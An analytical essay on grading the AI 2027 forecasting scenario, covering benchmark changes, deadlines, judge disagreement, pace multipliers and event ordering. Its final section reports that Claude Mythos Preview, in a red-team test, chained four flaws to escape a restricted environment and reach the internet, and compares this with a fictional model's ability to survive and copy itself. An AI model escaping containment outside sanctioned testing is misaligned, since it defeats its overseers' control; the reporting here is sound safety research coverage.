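One incident is enough to make the prediction false if we read only the main sentence. With the footnote, the answer depends on how much of Grok's behaviour its users caused. A defender could also argue that the sentence is only about OpenBrain, since the surrounding passage describes Agent-1, and that xAI was not the leading company. That reading is weak because the examples AI 2027 gives are from Google and Microsoft.

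The footnote deserves weight because the authors published it three months before the incident rather than adding it afterwards. Even so, "no longer any" leaves no room for exceptions, and by the authors' own account Grok's users were only part of the cause, so a miss seems the fairer grade. A claim that such incidents had become rarer might have held up, but checking it would have required a count of incidents in each year.

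### Choosing a measure

Even a numerical prediction can be hard to grade if the measure changes after the forecast. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025. By that autumn, the test's maintainers had replaced it with a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a review posted on LessWrong that October, at first compared the prediction with scores on the new test without mentioning the change. When a reader pointed this out, the reviewer acknowledged the switch but argued that the two tests were interchangeable for grading the prediction.

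The best evidence on that is how the same systems did on both versions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old test and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the old test and 31% on the new one. Since one system scored higher on the new test and the other scored lower, no single correction converts old scores into new ones. On the new test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October. A critic in the comments estimated the best result on the old test at only about 56%.

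A strict grader would use only the original OSWorld and record a miss. But researchers had largely stopped using that version because of its bugs, so its best score might be low only because nobody had tried the newest systems on it. A charitable grader would accept the new version and record a hit about a month late. I would accept it too, because skilled people score around 70% on both versions and AI 2027 compared its prediction with that human score. The grade should still come with a note about the change, since a difference of seven or eight points between versions is larger than the three points by which Sonnet 4.5 missed the target.

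AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but graders disagreed about which actual scores to compare with it. AI Futures Project gives the best result as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits the same model with 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September. It includes results for which a model makes several attempts in parallel and another system picks the best. A critic objected that the extra attempts might cost more than paying a person to do the work, and its author replied that the test measures ability, not cost. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether such results count, so the prediction missed by 3 to 10.5 points, depending on which score is used.

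For some claims, the available evidence measures something slightly different from what was predicted. In the scenario, Agent-1 could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons. AI Futures Project called this "on track" because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capability to "High" and Anthropic had applied its third safety level, ASL-3. A commenter objected that both were precautions. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and the studies behind the decisions mainly tested whether AI helps novices, with much less evidence about laboratory work or experts. The objection is sound, because a company's safety level depends on how cautious its managers are as well as on what its models can do.

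### Fixing a deadline

AI 2027 dates its early chapters only "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025". *Checking in on AI-2027* took the first to mean August. In the comments, its author read August as "by the end of August", which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month late. Another reader took it as August in general, which made the model a month and a half late. If "mid" covers the two middle quarters of the year, the model arrived a day before the period ended.

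The end of a year is clearer, but it still has to be stated. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the last day of 2025 as their cutoff, which excluded two strong coding models released a few weeks later. The prediction market's creator didn't announce until August 2025, after the market had opened, that "Late 2026" meant the end of 2026.

Some forecasters want credit for events that come a little late. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 12 of his predictions for 2009 as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years. He argued that he had made his predictions by decade and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not a few years. For the same reason, he wrote that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he would lose his bet on the date, but his vision of the future would still be essentially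 correct.

His argument is reasonable if the dispute is about whether something will ever happen, but it does not help someone who needs to know when. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, instead holds its own predictions to their twelve-month deadline, on the grounds that a forecast that cannot be wrong about timing is not a forecast. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. Benaich's team marked this as a miss in 2019 and kept the grade even though chips had become central to the dispute by 2022.

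A grader can allow some extra time and still enforce a deadline. Armstrong gave Kurzweil until 2011, partly because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. He set this limit before the volunteers began and applied it to every prediction. If a grader extends the deadline just for predictions that almost came true, the success rate can only go up.

### Picking a judge

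Kurzweil's predictions show how much a forecast's score can depend on who grades it. He reviewed all 147 himself in 2010. Armstrong then recruited volunteers, nine of whom rated at least some of the 172 statements, making 531 assessments in total. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A second group volunteered through Youtopia, a website that awards points for good deeds. They chose which statements to rate and made 204 assessments.

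| Judge | True or nearly true | False or nearly false | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | About 12% undecided |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | About 13% undecided |

Kurzweil's explanations account for some of the gap. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing, among other things, music players worn on sleeves and a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" after counting the printer on a person's desk and noting that one chip may soon contain several processors.

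But the 44-point gap between Kurzweil and the nine volunteers reflects more than bias in his own favour. The volunteers worked under a stricter rule, since Armstrong had told them to give no benefit of the doubt and to read ambiguous words as a reader in 1999 would have. They may also have known less than Kurzweil about recent technology. Misunderstandings tend to lower a forecaster's score, because most mistaken readings of a prediction describe things that did not happen. Even the two volunteer groups, who had nearly the same instructions, differed by 12 points.

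Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own accuracy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reached a similar conclusion. The judgment that he was an acceptable forecaster is less certain, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 people assessed 105 statements, and about a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true. The standard deviation of the ratings for a statement was typically 0.97 points on the five-point scale, compared with 2 for an even split between "true" and "false". The assessors agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they rated false and most of which were about virtual reality. They disagreed most over whether computing was "everywhere"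 and a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

Self-grading can be strict. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave themselves a very low mark for AI research uplift. They had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, but still measured progress from the original, higher estimate. Kokotajlo told Second Thoughts that uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected, though from a lower starting point, and described their grading as being "pretty harsh on ourselves".

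AI judges are cheap enough to use on every claim, but their answers differ too. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, checked ten of its author's January forecasts with help from the models Fable and Sol. One forecast was that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. The author leaned towards Sol's answer and recorded the result as unclear.

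Another forecast was that an AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI had proved new theorems by then, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone. The forecast's author had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the Slack sentence the same way. Readers had only the words to go on when they decided whether to believe the forecast, even though forecasters know best what they meant.

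### From grades to a percentage

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not grade their qualitative predictions separately, so nobody can turn "most" into a percentage without regrading each passage. The independent tracker has a separate status for each of its 53 predictions. Its creator, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, gave each prediction a page with the original claim, the evidence on both sides, the status and a note of what would change it. AI agents gather new evidence, at first monthly and later weekly, and the creator approves each change of status. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

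| Counted as successes | Predictions included | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 14/53 = 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 27/53 = 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | 44, without the untestable | 27/44 = 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | 31, without the emerging ones too | 27/31 = 87% |

The creator's published figure of 51% counts the nine untestable predictions as failures, which is too harsh, and the ten on-track predictions as successes, which is too generous because "on track" is itself a forecast that a prediction will come true. The 61% figure corrects only the first problem. The 87% figure is the least defensible because it leaves out 13 predictions for which the evidence was still weak, and a grader would expect to find weak evidence for a failing prediction.

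The tracker has six statuses, including one for predictions that are behind schedule, but none for predictions that turned out false. It also mixes claims about 2025 with claims about 2027. A claim about 2027 can succeed early but usually can't fail until its date has passed, so early successes enter the record before failures do. The creator's main finding, that risks are arriving before the capabilities expected to produce them, also depends on which statuses count as an arrival.

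It would be better to include only predictions whose dates have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does something close to this for well-known public predictions about AI. As of August 2026, it had settled 5 of its 12 forecasts, with one hit and four misses, and its 20% success rate excluded the other seven. Five forecasts are too few to tell us much, but it is clear what the percentage measures.

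The State of AI Report has the longest record. It graded 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A partial hit was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because a different company did what was forecast or a number fell just short. The strict success rate is 33/69, or 48%. It rises to 57% with half credit for partial hits and 67% with full credit.

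The difference is larger in single years. The team recorded three misses both for the forecasts it made in 2024 and for those it made in 2025, but hits fell from five to two and partial hits rose from two to five. The strict rate therefore fell from 50% to 20%, and the rate with half credit for partial hits fell from 60% to 45%. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the 2026 report requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest. If the team was less firm about this in earlier years, a change in grading would explain some of the fall.

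### Rules, judges and two grades

The best protection against a convenient reading is to write the resolution rule before the event, which is still possible for the chapters on 2027. For the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, a strict rule written now could count the prediction as correct if, by the end of June 2027, the US government or the affected company has publicly accused the Chinese state of copying a leading American company's best model during February. The charitable version could accept a theft at any time from December 2026 to April 2027. Both versions need a third result, "cannot be determined", since the victim might keep a theft secret. The creator of the prediction market avoided this problem by leaving out questions like whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1.

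A rule for settling a benchmark forecast should also name a substitute in case the maintainers replace the test, and should state whether results from many parallel attempts count. For broad terms, the definition matters most. The last of the nine new forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Lee contrasts it with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. The survey's median forecast was 2050. Without a definition for the first forecast, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap is disagreement about the future and how much is a difference in meaning. Other forecasts on the list are much easier to settle, such as one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable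 for purchases made by AI agents.

Several judges should then apply the rules without seeing one another's grades or, as far as possible, knowing which forecast a claim comes from. An organiser could reword the claims to remove names like OpenBrain and mix them with claims from a sceptic's forecast for the same period. Lenient grading would then benefit both forecasts, and the sceptic's claims would supply the comparison that Kurzweil's assessors lacked.

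Finally, a grader should publish a strict and a charitable grade for each claim and explain any difference. For the Slack sentence, the strict grade would be a miss on most readings and the charitable grade would be a hit. Some claims get the same grade on any reading. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but AI Futures Project estimates the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, so that claim is a miss. The scenario also gave the leading company $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion, so that claim is a hit.

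## Measuring how late the scenario is running

Measuring the delay distinguishes a prediction that comes true a week late from one that never comes true, whereas a strict grader gives both the same mark. The lag is the calendar time between the date the scenario gave an event and the date it happened. The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The AI Futures Project used pace multipliers to grade the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025.

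A one-month lag can mean different speeds, depending on when the event was due. If the scenario placed an event four months after its publication in April 2025 and the event took five, progress was 4/5 as fast as depicted, a speed multiplier of 0.8. If the scenario placed it 20 months after publication and it took 21, the multiplier is about 0.95. A steady multiplier produces a growing lag. At 0.8, an event due after four months comes one month late, and an event due after 20 months comes five months late.

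A percentage increase in time can also be confused with a percentage drop in speed. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, its author argued that models had nearly reached the August 2025 benchmark targets in five months instead of four, and called this about 25% slower. Taking 25% more time means progress was 20% slower. The estimate also counts near misses as hits, since it relied on two Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores that were each three points below their targets.

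A grader can give only a minimum lag for an event that hasn't happened yet. In the scenario, China's leadership pulls the country's AI research together in mid-2026. AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that it would probably have heard if this had happened, which put the minimum lag at a month or two.

### Two ways to calculate the multiplier

A grader can fix a date and divide the progress made by the progress predicted, or fix a level and divide the time the scenario allowed by the time reality took. Take a quantity that starts at b and that the scenario has reaching a target g after D months. In reality it stands at a after D months and reaches g after T months. The two multipliers are

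By progress: (a − b) / (g − b)

By time: D / T

If the real quantity grows by the same amount r every month, then a − b equals rD and g − b equals rT, so r cancels and both multipliers equal D/T. With uneven growth they usually differ. The multiplier by time is the higher of the two if progress speeds up after the deadline, because the target is then reached sooner than it would have been at the earlier pace, and the lower if progress slows down.

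Many quantities in AI grow by a percentage each month, and for these the multiplier depends on whether progress is counted in the original units or in doublings. For example, a scenario's time horizon might start at one hour and double every four months, while the real one starts at the same length and doubles every six. After a year, the predicted horizon is eight hours and the real one is four. The real horizon reaches eight hours after 18 months, so the multiplier by time is 12/18, or 0.67. Counted in hours, the real horizon has grown by three in the first year instead of the predicted seven, which gives 0.43. Counted in doublings, it has completed two of the predicted three, which gives 0.67 again.

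Doublings are the better unit here because they turn both curves into straight lines. After two years the scenario's figure is 64 hours and the real figure is 16, so the multiplier in hours has dropped from 0.43 to 0.24 even though neither doubling time has changed, while the multiplier in doublings is still 0.67.

The multiplier by time is usually more useful for measuring lateness, but a grader can't calculate it until reality reaches the target. Before then, the grader can find when the scenario reached today's actual level. This works only if the scenario gives enough values to estimate the levels between its dates.

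### A benchmark, a valuation and a revenue figure

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project, the best actual score was 74.5%. The score had risen by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a multiplier of 0.19 measured by progress. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, still short of the target. If "mid-2025" ended in August, the scenario allowed five months for a rise that took more than nine, so the multiplier measured by time is below 5/9, or 0.56.

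The starting score is also disputed. A critic in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that the highest score on the benchmark's own website in April 2025 was 65.4%. Anthropic had reported 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with many parallel attempts. The critic compared that score with the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at the end of September, also with parallel attempts. The table gives the multiplier for several such choices, all with a target of 85% at the end of August.

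| Starting score | Later score | Months | Points per month, actual | Points per month, predicted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74.5%, end of August | 5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| 72% | 81%, end of December | 9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 65.4% | 74.5%, end of August | 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.46 |
| 70.3% | 82%, end of September | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.66 |

The critic's two scores have the advantage of both coming from parallel attempts. But the critic noted that most of the gain between them came early. Between May and September the best score with parallel attempts rose by only 1.8 points, and at that rate it would have taken almost seven more months to reach 85%. Whichever scores are used, the prediction ran well behind schedule, but the data are far too imprecise to justify a multiplier with two decimal places.

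OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, a leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached it in October, about four months late, and AI Futures Project's multiplier was about 0.44. Using only the months, the multiplier by time could be anywhere from 0.28 (1 June and 31 October) to 0.49 (30 June and 1 October). The predicted date was so soon after publication that moving either date by a few weeks changes the multiplier a lot.

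The progress method works badly for valuations because a private company's official valuation changes only when investors buy shares at a new price. If no such sale took place between April and October, OpenAI's valuation had made no progress by the end of June, so the multiplier was zero. The valuation then jumped by $200 billion in one step.

Such jumps make a valuation's multiplier unstable. A few months after the February grading, Lifland said that valuations were about on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. He relied on private trading in existing shares, which valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly above $1 trillion. OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion. Measured as percentage growth from $300 billion, that gives a multiplier of 0.87, still twice the February figure.

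OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against the $18 billion predicted for the end of 2025. The ratio of those figures, 1.11, compares revenue levels rather than pace. A grader can estimate the pace using the scenario's next figure, $55 billion at the end of 2026. Assuming constant percentage growth between the two dates, the scenario passes $20 billion about five weeks into 2026. OpenAI was therefore about five weeks early after nine months, a pace multiplier of about 1.13.

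The published grades fit this estimate. According to Lifland, AI Futures Project's average for revenue and valuation was about 0.80. With valuation at 0.44, revenue must have been about 1.16. The average alone doesn't show that revenue was ahead of schedule while valuation was less than half as fast.

### The misdrawn time-horizon curve

AI Futures Project reports that METR's coding time horizon at an 80% success rate moved at 1.04 times the pace of one curve and 0.66 times the pace of another. Both multipliers use the same measurements of real AI systems, but they use different curves to represent the scenario's prediction.

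The lower figure uses the curve the authors first published. They drew it with a simple formula in which each doubling of the horizon takes 15% less time than the one before, adjusted so that the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right time. Their full forecasting model also included AI speeding up AI research, which the formula captured only crudely through the shrinking doubling times. They meant the curve to show the scenario's pace rather than their median forecast, but it did not match the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

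*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, posted in June 2025 by a writer called titotal, revealed the mismatch. The authors agreed that the graph was not faithful to the model and apologised. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also reports that they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The main correction to the model itself, which fixed a separate error, would have made its median date for the superhuman coder about nine months later.

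The higher figure is based on a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. That run's horizon in 2025 is lower than the drawn curve's. Counting from April 2025, the real horizon at the end of 2025 matched the drawn curve's value for about the start of October, a lag of three months. It matched the central run's value for the second week of January 2026, a lead of about eleven days.

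Replacing a curve that shows a delay with one that shows none ought to make readers suspicious, but AI Futures Project admitted the error in the summer of 2025, when most of that year's results were still unknown. Which curve to use depends on what the grader wants to test. Readers could see the drawn curve in April 2025, so 0.66 is the right figure for judging what AI 2027 told the public, while 1.04 is better for judging the model. AI Futures Project adds that its newer model would have given a figure in between.

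The disagreement will be much larger for 2026. The old model's central run has an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, at the end of the year. A path that the authors built by hand in their newer model, also meant to follow the scenario's speed, has 2,000 hours, or about one working year. An AI with a horizon of one working month would be ahead of the first path and about three and a half doublings behind the second. The authors should say which path to use before anyone grades the end of 2026.

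METR has also updated its test. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) describes the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which adds longer tasks and removes flawed ones. On this version, the time horizons of recent models grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, whereas METR had earlier estimated four months for the period since 2024. Over nine months, that is 2.5 doublings instead of 2.25. Changing the test can therefore move the multiplier by about a tenth even if the AI systems stay the same. AI Futures Project adjusted for this before calculating its figure of 1.04.

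### Uplift and its starting point

The lowest grade, about 0.17, went to AI's uplift on software research. In the comments on AI Futures Project's February grading, Kokotajlo explained that the authors' estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. They had lowered their estimate of the starting level because of a randomised METR trial, published after they wrote AI 2027, in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools.

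The blogger Steve Newman took the grade to mean that uplift was 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that the slope was about as expected but the starting point was lower. Lifland explained that the figure was a pace, calculated from the authors' best guess for February 2026 and their unrevised estimate for April 2025. He mistakenly wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83 rather than 0.17.

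Some invented numbers show how different the possible readings are:

| | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the scenario | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Real uplift, as estimated later | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.20 |

Measured from the old starting point of 1.20, uplift has risen by 0.05, or 0.17 of the predicted rise of 0.30. Measured from the corrected starting point, it has risen by 0.20, or 0.67 of the predicted 0.30. Uplift is 1.25, which is 83% of the predicted level of 1.50. Newman quoted the 0.17 figure in a sentence about uplift as a share of its predicted level.

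A low starting level causes a fixed delay, while a shallow slope causes one that grows for as long as the slope stays shallower than the scenario's. In the example, the scenario reaches an uplift of 1.25 after a month and a half and reality reaches it after nine months, a lag of seven and a half months. The lower start accounts for four and a half of those months and the slower rise for the other three. A grader who reports only 0.17 combines the two delays and makes the slowdown look much worse than it is.

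The lower start is still an error. AI 2027 was wrong about the present, which should have been easier to estimate than the future, and actual uplift now has further to rise. AI Futures Project kept the low score for this reason in its August 2026 regrading, but conceded that "pace" describes uplift less naturally than it describes the other measures.

All of these estimates are partly guesswork, since nobody can observe uplift on research directly. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift on coding of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The surveys are not fully comparable, because the first figure is the median answer from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is an average. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or about three and a half doublings. Staff may exaggerate,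 but this doesn't affect the growth rate if they exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor each time. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the level, provided that enthusiasm for the tools hasn't grown as well.

### Ceilings, delays and hidden models

Scores on a percentage scale can't rise above 100%, so progress in points tends to slow near the top even if the systems keep improving. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* raised the possibility of diminishing returns above 80%. A grader can test this on SWE-bench with odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. The prediction implied that the odds would rise from 2.6 to 5.7, but by August they had reached 2.9. Measured in doublings of the odds, the multiplier is 0.16, slightly worse than the 0.19 in points, so the 100% ceiling doesn't explain the miss.

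The problem is more serious for time horizons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates from other test results that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. His estimate at an 80% success rate is only about six hours, so the measure used for grading AI 2027 has more room left, though not enough for the year-long horizons later in the scenario.

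Longer tasks would only partly solve this. METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a human, while most work that takes people months involves other people. METR therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds, more broadly, that AI is advancing faster than the tests built to measure it.

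Results also take time to appear. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* raised an OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. Someone who grades a prediction on the day of its deadline will sometimes record a lag that disappears a few weeks later, so it is better to wait and then date each result by when the system existed.

The public release date is a poor guide to when a company first had a model. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it six weeks later, on 7 April. AI 2027 mostly describes what its leading company has internally. If reality were exactly on schedule but a grader at the end of 2025 saw only public models that were six weeks behind, the multiplier would be about 0.85 rather than 1. A year later, the same delay would give 0.93. The bias disappears if the starting value also comes from public models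 and the delay hasn't changed, which is roughly the case for benchmark scores. It remains for uplift, and in August AI Futures Project began to estimate public and internal uplift separately.

Some quantities stay hidden for much longer. AI Futures Project guessed in February that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier, but said it was extremely uncertain. If the guess is wrong, the scenario's prediction about training runs may have been closer to schedule than its grade suggests.

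In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's progress. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company, using internal data and interviews with staff. It measured progress with an index that combines many tests into one score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the choice of scale matters for combined scores too.

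METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use this figure and conclude that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the same project had graded uplift as far behind. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 1.7 covers all AI progress, including gains from more computing power, while the earlier grade covered only software research.

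In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, though it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If AI accounts for half of the extra speed instead of 80%, the 1.7 falls to 1.45, and the five-month lead shrinks or disappears. METR called the 80% a very uncertain guess.

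## Getting the order of events right

A pace multiplier only makes sense if events are still happening in roughly the predicted order. AI Futures Project therefore checks whether events are on the scenario's path, and estimates a speed only if they are.

A scenario can get the order of events right and every date wrong. If events unfold at half the speed AI 2027 predicts, the superhuman coder arrives 46 months after publication instead of 23, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives after 56 months instead of 28. A uniform slowdown doesn't change the order because it multiplies every wait by the same factor.

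Events happen out of the predicted order when different causes delay them by different amounts. A reversal may be bad luck if the events were predicted a month apart, but luck is a less plausible explanation if they were predicted a year apart. A reversal is most informative when one event was supposed to cause the other. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding and then uses its automated coders to build the training exercises that teach Agent-3 to judge which research is worth doing. If a company built a superhuman researcher while people still wrote much of its code, the scenario would be wrong about how such a researcher gets built, even if it arrived on the predicted day.

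### Counting pairs

The simplest measure of order takes every possible pair of events and asks whether the two happened in the predicted order. Six events make 15 pairs. If C pairs are in the predicted order and D are reversed, then

Share in order = C / (C + D)

Kendall's tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for an exactly reversed one and about 0 for a random one. Without ties, it equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs minus 1, so it carries the same information as that share.

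Some events haven't happened yet. Statisticians call their dates censored, meaning we know only that they fall after a certain point. A grader can still count a pair if one of its events has happened, because that event came first, but has to leave the pair out if neither has.

Here are six milestones from the scenario. The Pentagon and software-flaw dates come from FutureSearch's April 2026 retrospective, *AI 2027 Update*. The last date for China and for the superhuman coder is the date of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which in August was still forecasting the arrival of the weaker automated coder.

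| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | Not by August 2026 |
| Pentagon contracts directly with a leading AI company | Late 2026 | July 2025 |
| AI finds and exploits software flaws on a large scale | Early 2027 | April 2026 |
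| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Not by August 2026 |

Ten pairs of events are in the predicted order, assuming that OpenAI's revenue passed $18 billion after October. Four are reversed. The Pentagon contract came before the valuation, the revenue and China's nationalisation, and the flaw-finding AI also came before China's nationalisation. The order of China's nationalisation and the superhuman coder is undecided. Of the 14 decided pairs, 10 (71%) are in the predicted order, and tau is 0.43.

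That is better than chance would produce on average, but six events are too few to be convincing. Of the 720 possible orders of six events, 14% have four reversals or fewer and 23% have five or fewer, so a random order would do this well about one time in five. A random order is also a weak comparison, because anyone would have expected a company worth $300 billion to reach $500 billion before it built a superhuman coder.

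The result also changes a lot with small decisions by the grader:

| Change to the list | In order | Reversed | Share | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 71% | 0.43 |
| Pentagon contract predicted for early 2026 | 11 | 3 | 79% | 0.57 |
| China's move predicted for early 2027 | 11 | 2 | 85% | 0.69 |
| Pentagon contract left out | 8 | 1 | 89% | 0.78 |
| Superhuman coder left out | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.20 |

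Both changes of date have some basis in the sources. The PDF edition of *AI 2027* has the Pentagon starting to contract with OpenBrain in late 2026, but FutureSearch quotes a differently worded version of the passage and dates it to early 2026. The chapter "China Wakes Up" covers mid-2026, but Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten has China waking up at about the same time as the US government, in early 2027. On that reading, China isn't late yet, and its pair with the flaw-finding AI becomes a tie.

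The superhuman coder in the last row shows a worse problem. It hasn't happened, so it counts as correctly placed after the four events that have, and it would keep those four correct pairs even if nobody ever built one. A forecaster could raise a scenario's tau by ending it with something impossible. A grader should report the share of correctly ordered pairs with and without the events that haven't happened, and set a deadline for each of those events.

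All four reversals involve a government. The two financial milestones, the flaw-finding AI and the superhuman coder are in the right order relative to one another. The State of AI Report has also had trouble predicting what governments will do. Counting partial hits as half, its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics. However, only four of those forecasts were about geopolitics, and the report scored 67% on policy.

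### Claude Mythos Preview and Agent-2

FutureSearch's forecasters adapted the timelines models behind AI 2027 before its publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer. They expected bottlenecks in research, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow the companies. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them at the time. A year later, FutureSearch found many of its specific predictions "scarily close to our reality", though it moved its own forecast for the superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

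Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's red team, which tests what harm its models could do, reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws without human help. The flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and were unknown to the software's makers. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In the scenario, Agent-2 reaches this level in early 2027. It is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since late February 2026 and announced it in April, ten months before the chapter in which OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. The usual description, "about a year early", is fair if we count from internal use.

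FutureSearch also matches Mythos to an earlier passage, set in late 2025, which says the training that teaches Agent-1 to code also makes it a good hacker. By that match, Mythos was a few months late. The scale of what Mythos found fits Agent-2 better. But in February 2026 AI Futures Project was still unsure how well AIs could hack on their own, so the prediction about Agent-1 may have come true late and the one about Agent-2 early, within a few months of each other.

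Mythos resembles Agent-2 in only some respects. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped. Anthropic's researchers told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it combined four flaws, reached the internet and emailed one of the researchers. FutureSearch concedes that this falls short of Agent-2's ability to survive on its own outside the company. Anthropic also held Mythos back from the public, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and gave it to about 40 organisations so they could repair their software. But Anthropic published its findings, while OpenBrain tells only about 250 company staff and officials what Agent-2 can do, though Chinese spies also know.

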